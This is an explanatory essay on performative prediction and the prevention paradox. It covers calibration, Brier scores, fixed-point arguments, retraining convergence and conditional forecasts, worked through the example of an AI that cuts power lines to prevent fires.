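# Performative prediction and the prevention paradox when an AI acts on its own forecasts

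## How forecasters are scored, and what changes when the forecaster acts

A forecast states what will happen, often with a probability, and people usually judge forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes. This works for weather because a forecast of rain does not cause rain. But a forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, and a forecast of an epidemic can lead a government to take the measures that stop it. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning prediction in which the forecast itself, or action taken on it, changes the thing predicted.

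Scoring becomes harder when one system both forecasts and acts. An AI that predicts a disaster and then acts to prevent it changes the outcome needed to check the prediction. If no disaster follows, the AI may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. An AI can also cause what it predicted and look accurate for that reason. Both possibilities matter when deciding how much authority to give such a system, because a good forecasting record is among the most natural reasons to trust it, especially when the people affected cannot check its predictions themselves.

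### Scoring a track record

A forecaster's track record consists of its past forecasts and their outcomes. Errors in its probabilities show up only over many forecasts, not in a single one. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been right, since one in five days with that forecast should be dry.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau reported an early check of calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He grouped 85 rain forecasts into five bands by stated probability and counted how often it rained in each. In the top band, where the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. In the bottom band, below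 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The stated probabilities were too high in every band from 20% upwards, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

Across the same 85 forecasts, rain did become more frequent with each step up in the stated probability. This is evidence of discrimination, which is how well a forecaster ranks cases where the event happens above cases where it doesn't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wet days had forecasts of 80% and 40%, and three dry days had forecasts of 60%, 20% and 10%. The wet day has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs of a wet day and a dry day, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every forecast would change the calibration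 but not the AUC, which depends only on the order of the forecasts.

The Brier score takes in both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the forecast and $y_i$ the outcome, and lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice the modern ones. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.21, more than twice as bad, because it assigns the same probability of rain to wet and dry occasions.

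Brier wanted such a score because forecasters were gaming the older ones. He complained that a forecaster often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect his marks than to work out the weather. Whether a scoring system encourages this depends on its formula. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) introduces the problem with a simple scheme that pays the forecaster an amount equal to the probability she gave to whatever actually happened. If she believes that rain has a 70% chance and says so, she earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. If she instead claims to be certain of rain, she earns 0.70 on average.

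A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. It is a scoring rule under which a forecaster who cannot influence the event gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. The squared penalty qualifies, as *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) explains. Let $p$ be the forecaster's real probability for the event and $x$ the probability it announces. The expected penalty is

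$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the squared term is zero when $x = p$. If the forecaster's real belief is 80%, the average penalty is 0.16 for announcing 80% and 0.20 for announcing either 60% or 100%. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers train large language models on the same quantity with its sign reversed.

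### The assumption that nobody can influence the event

In that derivation, $p$ is fixed, so the chance of rain stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. Most of the literature on scoring takes this for granted, but the computer scientist John McCarthy stated it explicitly in a 1956 paper. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote his fourth assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the predicted event.

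This still allows people to act on forecasts, as McCarthy's own set-up shows. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the paper's model. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The client acts on every forecast, and the payoff depends on both the action and the weather. A farmer who covers his hay changes how much the rain will cost him but not whether it rains, so the weatherman's forecast can still be scored the next morning.

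The assumption fails when the forecaster's action affects the event being forecast. McCarthy's letter also discusses business outcomes that depend on a contractor's own efforts, which he treated as a different and harder problem. He conjectured that if the outcome depends entirely on one contractor, the only way to motivate that person fully is to sell him the business. For outcomes that depend on several people, he said he did not even have precise theorems to conjecture.

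### The power-line example

Suppose an electricity company lets an AI cut the power to a line when it forecasts that the line will start a fire. In one year the AI does this 100 times, each time giving an 80% chance of fire if the power stays on. For simplicity, assume that a line without power cannot start a fire. The households that lose power cannot check the forecast, because they do not have the AI's data on wind, vegetation and equipment and cannot see whether the line would have started a fire.

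In such a case, "the chance of a fire on this line tonight" has two meanings. The no-action forecast is the probability of the event if the forecaster does not intervene, which is 80% for each of the 100 lines. The with-action forecast is the probability of the event given whatever the forecaster will do about it, which is zero for each of these lines. Both forecasts can be correct on the same night, and they differ only where the AI acts. If it gives some other line a 5% chance of fire and leaves the power on, both forecasts for that line are 5%.

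The households want to know whether the cut was necessary, and that depends on the no-action forecast. But that forecast assumed the power would stay on, so once the AI has cut it, there is no outcome to compare with the 80%. The with-action forecast does have an outcome, but scoring it doesn't answer the households' question. The AI could forecast a zero chance of fire on all 100 lines and earn a perfect Brier score when none burned, and this would be no evidence that any line had been dangerous. Anyone who confused the two forecasts and scored the 80% against a year without fires would conclude that the AI was wildly overconfident.

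A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by stating a conditional forecast, a set of forecasts with one for each possible action. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts global temperatures separately for several scenarios of air pollution. For the power line, the conditional forecast would be "80% with the power on, zero with it off". The line is either on or off on any one night, so the outcome under the other action still can't be observed.

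The no-action forecast is easier to check when the AI only advises than when it acts. Suppose that it sends warnings and a human operator follows nine out of ten. The chance of fire on a line with a warning is then 0.1 × 80%, or 8%. Over 100 warnings the operator leaves ten lines on, and about eight of them should start fires if the no-action forecast is sound. This sample is small and probably skewed, because the operator will tend to ignore the least convincing warnings, but it provides some evidence. The evidence exists because somebody other than the forecaster decided which lines to leave on. When the AI controls the switch and always acts on an 80% forecast, no such cases arise. The company can also no longer judge the forecast and the decision separately, since one system makes both.

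Limiting an AI to advice does not restore McCarthy's assumption. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building "oracle" AIs, which make forecasts but do not pursue goals of their own. Oesterheld and colleagues describe one that works for a newspaper and predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the prediction, so the AI affects the bank just by publishing it.

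The bank run is an example of a self-fulfilling forecast, which helps cause what it predicts, whereas a self-defeating forecast helps prevent what it predicts. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising COVID-19 cases that leads policymakers to introduce social distancing or vaccination, so that many of the cases never occur. Their formal definition is broader and covers any forecast that differs from the distribution of outcomes after it is issued, including one that influenced nobody and was simply wrong. The causal sense is the useful one for judging forecasters, because a forecaster should be credited for a forecast that failed by preventing a disaster and faulted for one that failed through ignorance.

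The labels apply to individual forecasts, not to systems. When the AI cuts the power, its forecast of a fire defeats itself. If it had also forecast that the households would have no electricity that evening, the same cut would have fulfilled that forecast. If it had forecast gusts of 90 km/h, the cut would not have affected the wind, and the forecast could have been scored against anemometer readings in the ordinary way.

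### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. Many people have called this the prevention paradox since 2020, but the name originally referred to a different idea, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in *Strategy of prevention* (1981), a paper on heart disease. As *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* summarises it, most of the burden of some diseases comes from people at low or moderate risk rather than high risk. This is surprising because people naturally assume that those in the most danger account for most of the cases.

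Most cases of a disease can arise among people at low risk, because there are so many more of them. Take a population of 100,000 in which 1,000 people have a 10% risk of some disease and the other 99,000 have a 1% risk. The high-risk group produces about 100 cases and everyone else about 990. *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?*, by Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, found this pattern in a group followed for 29 years. Most future cases of dementia arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed it.

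*Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* states Rose's paradox in terms of benefit, quoting him as saying that a measure can do a population much good while offering little to each person who takes part. This follows from the same arithmetic. If a change of diet halved the risk of the 99,000, it would prevent 495 cases but lower each person's risk by only half a percentage point.

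The phrase "prevention paradox" acquired its second meaning during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments closed schools and shops, infections in some places stayed well below the levels in the warnings, and people began to ask what the closures had been for. The German virologist Christian Drosten was using the phrase for this reaction by April 2020. People understandably confuse the two meanings, since the words describe the new one at least as well as the old one and both paradoxes make prevention unpopular. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* notes that public support for a measure may be weak when many people must change their habits and only a few of them would otherwise have fallen ill. The pandemic had that problem too, since many of the people governments told to stay at home were at low risk themselves.

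But Rose's paradox is about who gets the benefit, while the newer one is about not knowing whether there was any. Rose's would remain even if everybody knew exactly how many cases a measure had prevented, and researchers can observe it by counting cases in each risk group. To avoid using the same name for both, some writers call the newer one the preparedness paradox, although that name also appears in the record of a 1949 congressional hearing, where it referred to the cost of keeping an army ready.

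The usual account of the preparedness paradox also assumes that the danger was real. It describes people who wrongly conclude that a danger was never serious, when in fact preparation averted it. When an AI acts on its own forecasts, an observer needs to find out whether the danger was real, and the people who doubt it may be right. Households would see the same year of 100 power cuts and no fires whether the AI's 80% was accurate or it had cut the power to 100 harmless lines.

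## How a forecast feeds back into what it predicts

The power-line example assumed that a correct forecast existed, whether or not anyone could check it. But when a forecast changes the outcome, there may be no correct forecast. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that a forecast published with authority sets off economic activity that changes the outcome and makes the forecast wrong. Morgenstern thought this set all forecasts about society apart from forecasts of natural events.

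A forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for their reaction. Suppose a health agency announces the probability that an epidemic will fill the hospitals. That probability is 80% if nobody is alarmed, but people take more care when they hear a higher figure, so announcing a probability $p$ makes the actual probability $0.8 - 0.6p$. If the agency announces 80%, the actual probability falls to 32%. If it announces 32%, people take less care and the actual probability is about 61%. If it announces 50%, the actual probability is also 50%, so the forecast is correct even though it changed people's behaviour.

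### The fixed-point argument of 1954

Two papers published in 1954 showed that, under fairly general conditions, there is a forecast that will still come true after it is made public. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices and distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect on events. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

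For a single probability the argument takes a few lines. Let $R(p)$ be the probability that results when the forecaster announces $p$. The announcement is correct if $R(p) = p$, which makes $p$ a fixed point of $R$. Assume that $R$ is continuous, so that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. Now consider the gap $R(p) - p$ at the two ends of the scale:

$$R(0) - 0 \ge 0, \qquad R(1) - 1 \le 0.$$

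Both hold because $R$ is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero at some point, and the forecast is correct there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with the fact that nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without touching the diagonal, leaving the square or lifting the pencil.

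More than one forecast can be correct. If the chance of a bank run responds to the forecast as $R(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$, then 0, 50% and 100% are all correct forecasts, and the chance of a run depends on which one the forecaster publishes. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) connects this to how people respond to one another. Bank customers are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, while drivers avoiding a traffic jam are "hermits", who do the opposite. In the paper's model, when nearly everyone is a tracker and people fully believe the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not.

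The 1954 result is limited because a correct forecast can exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster has to know the whole function $R$, including how far people will believe the announcement, and that the correct forecast changes with the degree of belief. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, also notes that the 1954 papers gave no procedure for finding the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in richer settings a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

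### Stable and optimal predictors

Machine-learning researchers mostly ignored the problem until 2020, when Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt proposed a framework for it. The economists had studied one forecast about a whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each case from that case's features, such as the wind, vegetation and equipment around a power line. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the cases and their outcomes come from a fixed distribution that the model's predictions do not affect.

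The 2020 framework replaces that fixed distribution with a distribution map, the function that gives, for each predictor put to use, the distribution of outcomes that follows from its use. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that determine a model's predictions (its parameters), then $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys that model. Let $\ell(\theta; z)$ be the model's error, or loss, on a case $z$, for example the squared error. A model's risk is its average loss on some distribution $Q$:

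$$\text{Risk}(\theta, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its use produces, $\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$. The model's parameters $\theta$ appear twice because the model being tested also helps determine the test data.

There are then two ways for a model to be the best one. A performatively stable predictor is one that no alternative beats on the data its own use produces. A performatively optimal predictor has the lowest error when every candidate is judged on the data its own use would produce. In symbols,

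$$\theta_{\text{PS}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})), \qquad \theta_{\text{PO}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

In the first formula the data stay fixed while the candidates vary. In the second, each candidate brings its own data.

The stable forecast can differ from the performatively optimal one. Suppose that a bank's chance of a run is $0.1 + 0.6p$, where $p$ is the published forecast. The stable forecast is 25%, since publishing 25% produces a 25% chance, and its expected Brier score is 0.1875. A forecast of zero is wrong, because the chance of a run is then 10%, but its expected Brier score is 0.10, the lowest of any forecast. It is performatively optimal because it makes a run rarer and therefore easier to predict.

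Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the error learning and steering. If $\varphi$ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a replacement $\theta$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\varphi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\varphi))\big].$$

The first part measures how well the replacement fits present conditions, which is ordinary learning. The bracket measures how much using the replacement moves the world towards or away from its predictions, which is steering. For the bank, a forecast of zero would score 0.25 on the data that the 25% forecast produced, which is worse than the 25% forecast's own score of 0.1875. Steering would then lower the score by 0.15, leaving 0.10.

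Stability is much easier to verify than optimality. A company can collect data while its model is in use, fit the best model to those data, and see whether it beats the current one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never reveal a better model, even when one exists. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research since 2020, explains that nobody can certify an optimum this way, because that would require knowing how every alternative model would perform on the data it would have produced. In general, neither property implies the other, although under some conditions a stable model comes close to the optimum.

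Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the framework's basic distribution map has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data, whatever people experienced before. This simplification matters for a system in long use. Households that had lived through a year of power cuts they thought pointless might not respond to the next one as they did to the first. Researchers have built extensions with memory, but the most cited results come from the version without it.

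Predictions can also change either the outcome or the features used to predict it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. The prediction changes whether a student graduates but not the past record it was based on. Loan applicants, by contrast, may change their payment patterns because they know a model will use them, which alters the features themselves. The power-line AI's case resembles the schools', because cutting the power affects the fire but not the wind used to forecast it.

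### Retraining until the forecast stops changing

Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the new data, fit a new model to those data and deploy that one. In the notation above, each round computes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_k)).$$

If this process settles, it settles at a performatively stable model, because fitting the latest data then returns the model already in use. Whether it settles depends on how strongly the model affects the data.

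The case with one forecast and a linear response shows why. Let $R(p) = a + bp$, and suppose that the forecaster has enough data each round to measure the resulting frequency exactly. Under squared error the best forecast for the next round is that frequency, so $p_{k+1} = a + bp_k$. The stable forecast satisfies $p^* = a + bp^*$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$p_{k+1} - p^* = b\,(p_k - p^*).$$

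Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from the stable forecast by $b$, so the forecasts converge to the stable one whenever $b$ is strictly between −1 and 1. For the health agency, $b$ is −0.6. If the agency starts at 80%, its next forecasts are 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and so on, alternating below and above 50% as they approach it. If people reacted more strongly to the announcement, with $R(p) = 1 - p$, then $b$ would be −1. A correct forecast of 50% would still exist, as the 1954 argument guarantees, but an agency that started at 80% would alternate between 80% and 20% forever.

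In the bank example $b$ is 0.6. A forecaster who starts at zero and retrains each round moves to 10%, then 16%, then about 20%, and approaches the stable forecast of 25%. Each new forecast fits the latest data perfectly but has a higher error after deployment, rising from 0.10 at the start towards 0.1875, so retraining moves steadily away from the optimal forecast.

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved the general version for models with many parameters. It uses three quantities:

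- The sensitivity $\epsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Moving the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the distribution by at most $\epsilon d$, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change.
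- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A sharply curved loss pins the best model down firmly.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and each round then multiplies the distance from that model by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. The proof follows a change through one round. If two starting models differ by $d$, the data they produce differ by at most $\epsilon d$, so the slopes of the two losses differ by at most $\beta\epsilon d$. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the two retrained models can differ by at most $\beta\epsilon d/\gamma$. When that is smaller than $d$, every round brings the two models closer together, and repetition brings both to the same point.

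In the linear example, the loss is the squared error $(p - y)^2$, so $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both equal 2 and their ratio is 1. The sensitivity $\epsilon$ is the size of $b$, so the condition $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$ becomes the condition already found, that $b$ lies between −1 and 1. With $b$ at 0.6 or −0.6, ten rounds reduce the initial distance by more than 99%. The four researchers also showed that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. For example, an ordinary convex loss, which may be nearly flat around its lowest point, does not guarantee convergence.

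The theorem does not identify the best model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that step-by-step methods are sure to reach the performative optimum only if the performative risk as a whole is convex (bowl-shaped), a much stronger requirement. The bank's performative risk curves the other way, so it does not meet this requirement.

### What a threshold for action does

In the examples so far, people heard a forecast and gradually changed their behaviour, but a forecast can affect its own outcome without anybody believing it. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, discusses the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's example of a fire-control system, the machinery that aims a weapon. Grünbaum argued that the system's predictions alter their own outcomes while it obeys only natural laws. The predictions of an AI that controls a switch can also alter their own outcomes, and the AI will often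 intervene only when the predicted probability is above a threshold.

In a variation of the power-line example, the AI still cuts the power, but the switch now fails one time in ten. A dangerous line catches fire 80% of the time if the AI does nothing and 8% of the time (0.1 × 80%) if it acts. The AI acts whenever it forecasts at least a 50% chance of fire. The company retrains it every year on the previous year's fires and does not record which lines the AI tried to shut off.

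| Year | Forecast in use | What the AI does | Fires on 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Cuts the power | 8 |
| 2 | 8% | Leaves the power on | 80 |
| 3 | 80% | Cuts the power | 8 |
| 4 | 8% | Leaves the power on | 80 |

After the first year, the retrained model gives such lines an 8% chance of fire, so the AI stops cutting them. The fires return, the next model gives 80%, and the cycle starts again. Each model fits its training data but is badly wrong in the year the company uses it.

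More data of the same kind would not help, because no single forecast that accounts for the AI's action is correct here. A forecast below 50% leads to an 80% fire rate, and a forecast of 50% or more leads to an 8% fire rate. The argument of 1954 fails because the fire rate jumps from 80% to 8% at the threshold and never equals the forecast. Training on all past years together only hides the problem. After years 1 and 2 the pooled rate is 44%, so the AI stays idle in year 3. The pooled rate then rises to 56%, so the AI acts in year 4, which brings it back to 44%. Over time the pooled forecast drifts towards 50%, which is the threshold the company happened to choose, not the fire rate under either action.

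The company could smooth the jump by letting the AI act at random, with a probability that rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 45% to one at 55%. The response is then continuous, and a correct forecast exists at about 49.3%. Retraining will not converge to it, because within that band each extra point on the forecast lowers the fire rate by 7.2 points, a sensitivity of 7.2 where the theorem requires less than 1. A company that starts at 49% gets 51% in the next round, then 35%, then 80%, and is back in the cycle. The households would not want the correct forecast even if the company found it, because it stays correct only if the AI leaves the power on in about 57% of cases, on lines that are all equally dangerous.

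Perdomo's 2025 paper qualifies the claim that no correct forecast exists. He proves that a forecaster who randomises its forecasts can always achieve calibration in a broad sense, even if outcomes change abruptly with the forecast, and can do so efficiently from data. The calibration holds on average, across a collection of checks that the forecaster fixes in advance. For the power lines, the AI could announce 49.9% for 58% of the lines and 50% for the rest. The first group would burn 80% of the time and the second 8%, so about half the lines would burn overall, as announced. A check too coarse to separate 49.9% from 50% would not detect the error. Perdomo warns that such forecasts can be calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

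### Forecasting separately for each action

The forecast oscillates because the company uses one number for two situations. If it recorded what the AI did, it would find a fire rate of 80% on lines left on and 8% on lines where the AI acted, every year. The conditional forecast "80% if the AI does nothing, 8% if it acts" stays correct whichever the AI does next. Boeken and colleagues propose this remedy and work it out for a simplified epidemic.

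In one example, policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases exceeds one half. Many cases always occur without distancing and never occur with it. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so no single probability is correct. Suppose the forecaster instead gives a probability for each policy, and the policymakers choose the policy with the lower one. If the forecaster says that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, the policymakers choose distancing, few cases follow, and both probabilities are correct.

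The method works when the forecast has no effect on the outcome apart from its effect on the action. Boeken and colleagues write $P(Y \mid A, \text{do}(F))$ for the distribution of the outcome $Y$ when somebody issues the forecast $F$ and the action $A$ follows. They call the target forecast-invariant if

$$P(Y \mid A, \text{do}(F)) = P(Y \mid A),$$

so that once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference. Their Theorem 1 concerns causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. For any given graph, four statements are equivalent:

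1. Every causal model that fits the graph has a conditional forecast that is correct for the actions that can occur.
2. Every such model has a conditional forecast that is correct for all actions, including those that never occur.
3. The target is forecast-invariant in every such model.
4. The action separates the forecast from the outcome in the graph, which rules out any route of influence that bypasses the action.

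The least obvious step is from the first statement to the fourth, which Boeken and colleagues prove by counterexample. When some route from forecast to outcome bypasses the action, they construct a model in which the forecast's effect along that route gives the outcome a certain distribution exactly when the forecast leaves that distribution out. Every conditional forecast in that model is therefore wrong. The theorem concerns what the graph can guarantee, so a correct forecast may still exist in a particular case with such a route, for instance because the outcome responds smoothly enough for the 1954 argument to apply.

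A forecast often affects the outcome by more than one route. If the electricity company publishes its forecasts, residents near a line with an 80% rating may clear dry grass or stop using machinery outdoors. Fires then become rarer on that line even if the power stays on, so the forecast of 80% if the company does nothing is wrong because the company published it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar limit in lending. A high predicted risk of default can lead a bank to charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Forecasting separately for each interest rate could solve that problem but would not stop customers from rearranging their finances to suit the model.

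One response is to include the other routes in the condition. Boeken and colleagues allow $A$ to stand for several variables, so the company could forecast separately for each combination of power, grass clearing and machinery use. Three yes-or-no variables already require eight forecasts, and the company has to know which routes exist and record all of them. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They also mention that a team forecasting COVID-19 in Germany and Poland worked around the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect.

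Conditioning can also fail when the action depends on something else that affects the outcome. Suppose a human operator cuts every line that is smoking and uses the AI's forecast to decide about the others. A higher forecast makes her cut more of the lines without smoke, which changes the mix of lines she cuts and the mix she leaves on. The fire rate among the lines she cut then depends on the forecast, even though the forecast can affect fires only through her switch. For this reason, Boeken and colleagues assume in their main results that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

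Where their conditions hold, conditional forecasts also solve the retraining problem. Their Theorem 6 shows that one round of retraining on data that record the action produces a conditional forecast that is correct and performatively stable. The forecast is also performatively optimal if the loss measures only the mismatch between forecast and outcome, and not how predictable the outcome was. Rewarding a forecaster for reporting such a forecast honestly is a separate problem.

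A company that wants only the no-action forecast must also choose how to retrain. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), by the same three researchers, compares the two approaches. The no-action forecast does not minimise performative risk. If the forecast for the power lines is an 80% chance of fire, but the AI acts and 8% of lines burn, the Brier score is 0.59, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But the no-action forecast can be stable if retraining uses an estimate of what would have happened without the system, instead of the recorded fires.

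Both kinds of retraining need suitable records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied whether past data can reveal the effect of the forecasts themselves, and found that in general they cannot if the forecast is a fixed function of the features. If an AI gives 80% on every dry, windy night and 5% on every calm, damp one, nobody can tell from the records how much of the difference in outcomes came from the weather and how much from the forecast. They identify three situations in which the effects do come apart:

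- The forecasts contain some randomness, so that similar cases received different ones.
- The forecasts move in steps while the outcome otherwise varies smoothly with the features.
- The deployed model is more complex than the natural relationship between features and outcomes.

All three require the company to have saved the forecasts along with the outcomes, which many data sets leave out.

Theorem 6 has the stricter requirement that every action keep occurring whatever the forecast. An AI that always cuts the power at a forecast of 80% violates this requirement. The company can correct the figure "8% if the AI acts" every year because new data keep arriving. But it gets no new data on what happens when the AI does nothing, so that figure stays the same. If it is too high, the AI will keep cutting the power because of it.

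## The prevented outcome and the missing score

The switch sometimes fails when the AI tries to cut the power, so a few lines still burn. A sceptical household might try to estimate the original risk from those fires, but it would also need to know how well the cuts work.

### Working backwards from the fires

Let $r$ be the true no-action risk of a fire, and let $e$ be the share of those fires that the action prevents. The fire rate that people observe is then

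$$q = r(1 - e).$$

With a risk of 0.8 and an action that prevents 90% of fires, $q$ is 0.08, so 8 of 100 lines burn. An alarmist AI might also forecast 80%, but for lines whose true risk is only 16%, and take an action that prevents only half of the fires. Its fire rate is 0.16 × 0.5, also 0.08. The accurate AI prevented 72 fires and the alarmist one prevented 8, but both have the same record of 100 warnings, 100 attempted cuts and 8 fires.

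A longer record would not separate them, since 10,000 lines would include about 800 fires in either case. There is one equation with two unknowns, the risk and the share of fires the action prevents. A fire rate of 8% fits any risk from 8%, if the action is useless, to 100%, if it prevents 92% of fires. The household can conclude only that the risk was at least 8%, assuming that cutting the power never starts a fire. If the action prevents every fire, $q$ is zero whatever the risk was, so the household learns nothing about the risk.

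Anyone who knew $e$ could calculate the risk as $q/(1-e)$, but the better the action works, the more precisely they would need to know $e$. At a fire rate of 8%, an $e$ of 0.90 implies a risk of 80%, while an $e$ of 0.85 implies 53%. Dividing by $1-e$ also magnifies chance variation in the fire rate. When 8 lines in 100 burn, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying fire rate runs from about 3.5% to 15%. So even if the company knew that $e$ was exactly 0.90, it could conclude from one year's fires only that the risk was probably above 35%.

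The company can still tell the two AIs apart if power switches sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to fire risk and it logs the failures. Ten of the accurate AI's switches would have failed, and eight of those ten lines would have burned. For the alarmist AI, fifty switches would have failed, and eight of those lines would have burned. Each failure works as a withheld action, because the AI makes its forecast but chance keeps it from acting. Most preventive measures leave no such log. If a hospital gives a drug to 100 patients, all 100 receive it, and nobody can see which of those who stay well were ever in danger.

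### What prevention does to the score

Each fire that the AI prevents raises the Brier penalty on its 80% forecast from 0.04 to 0.64. If nobody acted, fires would follow 80% of these forecasts, and the accurate AI's average penalty would be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Once the AI acts, fires follow only 8% of them, and its average penalty rises to 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.64 = 0.592. Always forecasting 50% would give an average penalty of 0.25.

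For any forecaster whose no-action forecast is correct, the earlier formula for the expected penalty gives a score after action of

$$(re)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term comes entirely from prevention. It is zero if the action does nothing and grows as the action improves.

| | Accurate AI | Alarmist AI |
|---|---|---|
| True no-action risk | 80% | 16% |
| Share of fires prevented | 90% | 50% |
| Score of the 80% forecast if nobody acts | 0.16 | 0.544 |
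| Score of the 80% forecast after action | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| Score of an 8% with-action forecast | 0.074 | 0.074 |

The scores would have clearly separated the two AIs without action, but after action they are identical. Both AIs could instead announce the with-action forecast of 8%, which is well calibrated and scores far better. But that forecast is equally well calibrated for both, so the households still can't tell whether the cuts were worthwhile.

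Comparing the AI with a rival forecaster doesn't help either. Suppose a critic consistently forecasts a 10% chance of fire on these lines with the power on. If the accurate AI controls the switch, the critic is wrong by 70 percentage points but gets the better (lower) score, 0.074 against the AI's 0.592.

### Why the misses stay visible

Suppose the company has another 900 lines, which the AI gives a 5% chance of fire and leaves on, and 45 of them have fires. Everyone can see those 45 fires, and the AI warned of none of them. Of the 80 fires it correctly expected on the other 100 lines, only 8 occur.

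Medical researchers describe this kind of performance with four measures. Here, a forecast above the threshold counts as an alert. Sensitivity is the share of events that had an alert, and specificity is the share of non-events that had none. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by the event, and negative predictive value is the share of cases without an alert that were not followed by the event. The values for the 1,000 lines are as follows.

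| | If nobody acts | If the AI acts on its alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on 100 lines with an alert | 80 | 8 |
| Fires on 900 lines without one | 45 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 15% |
| Specificity | 98% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.53 |

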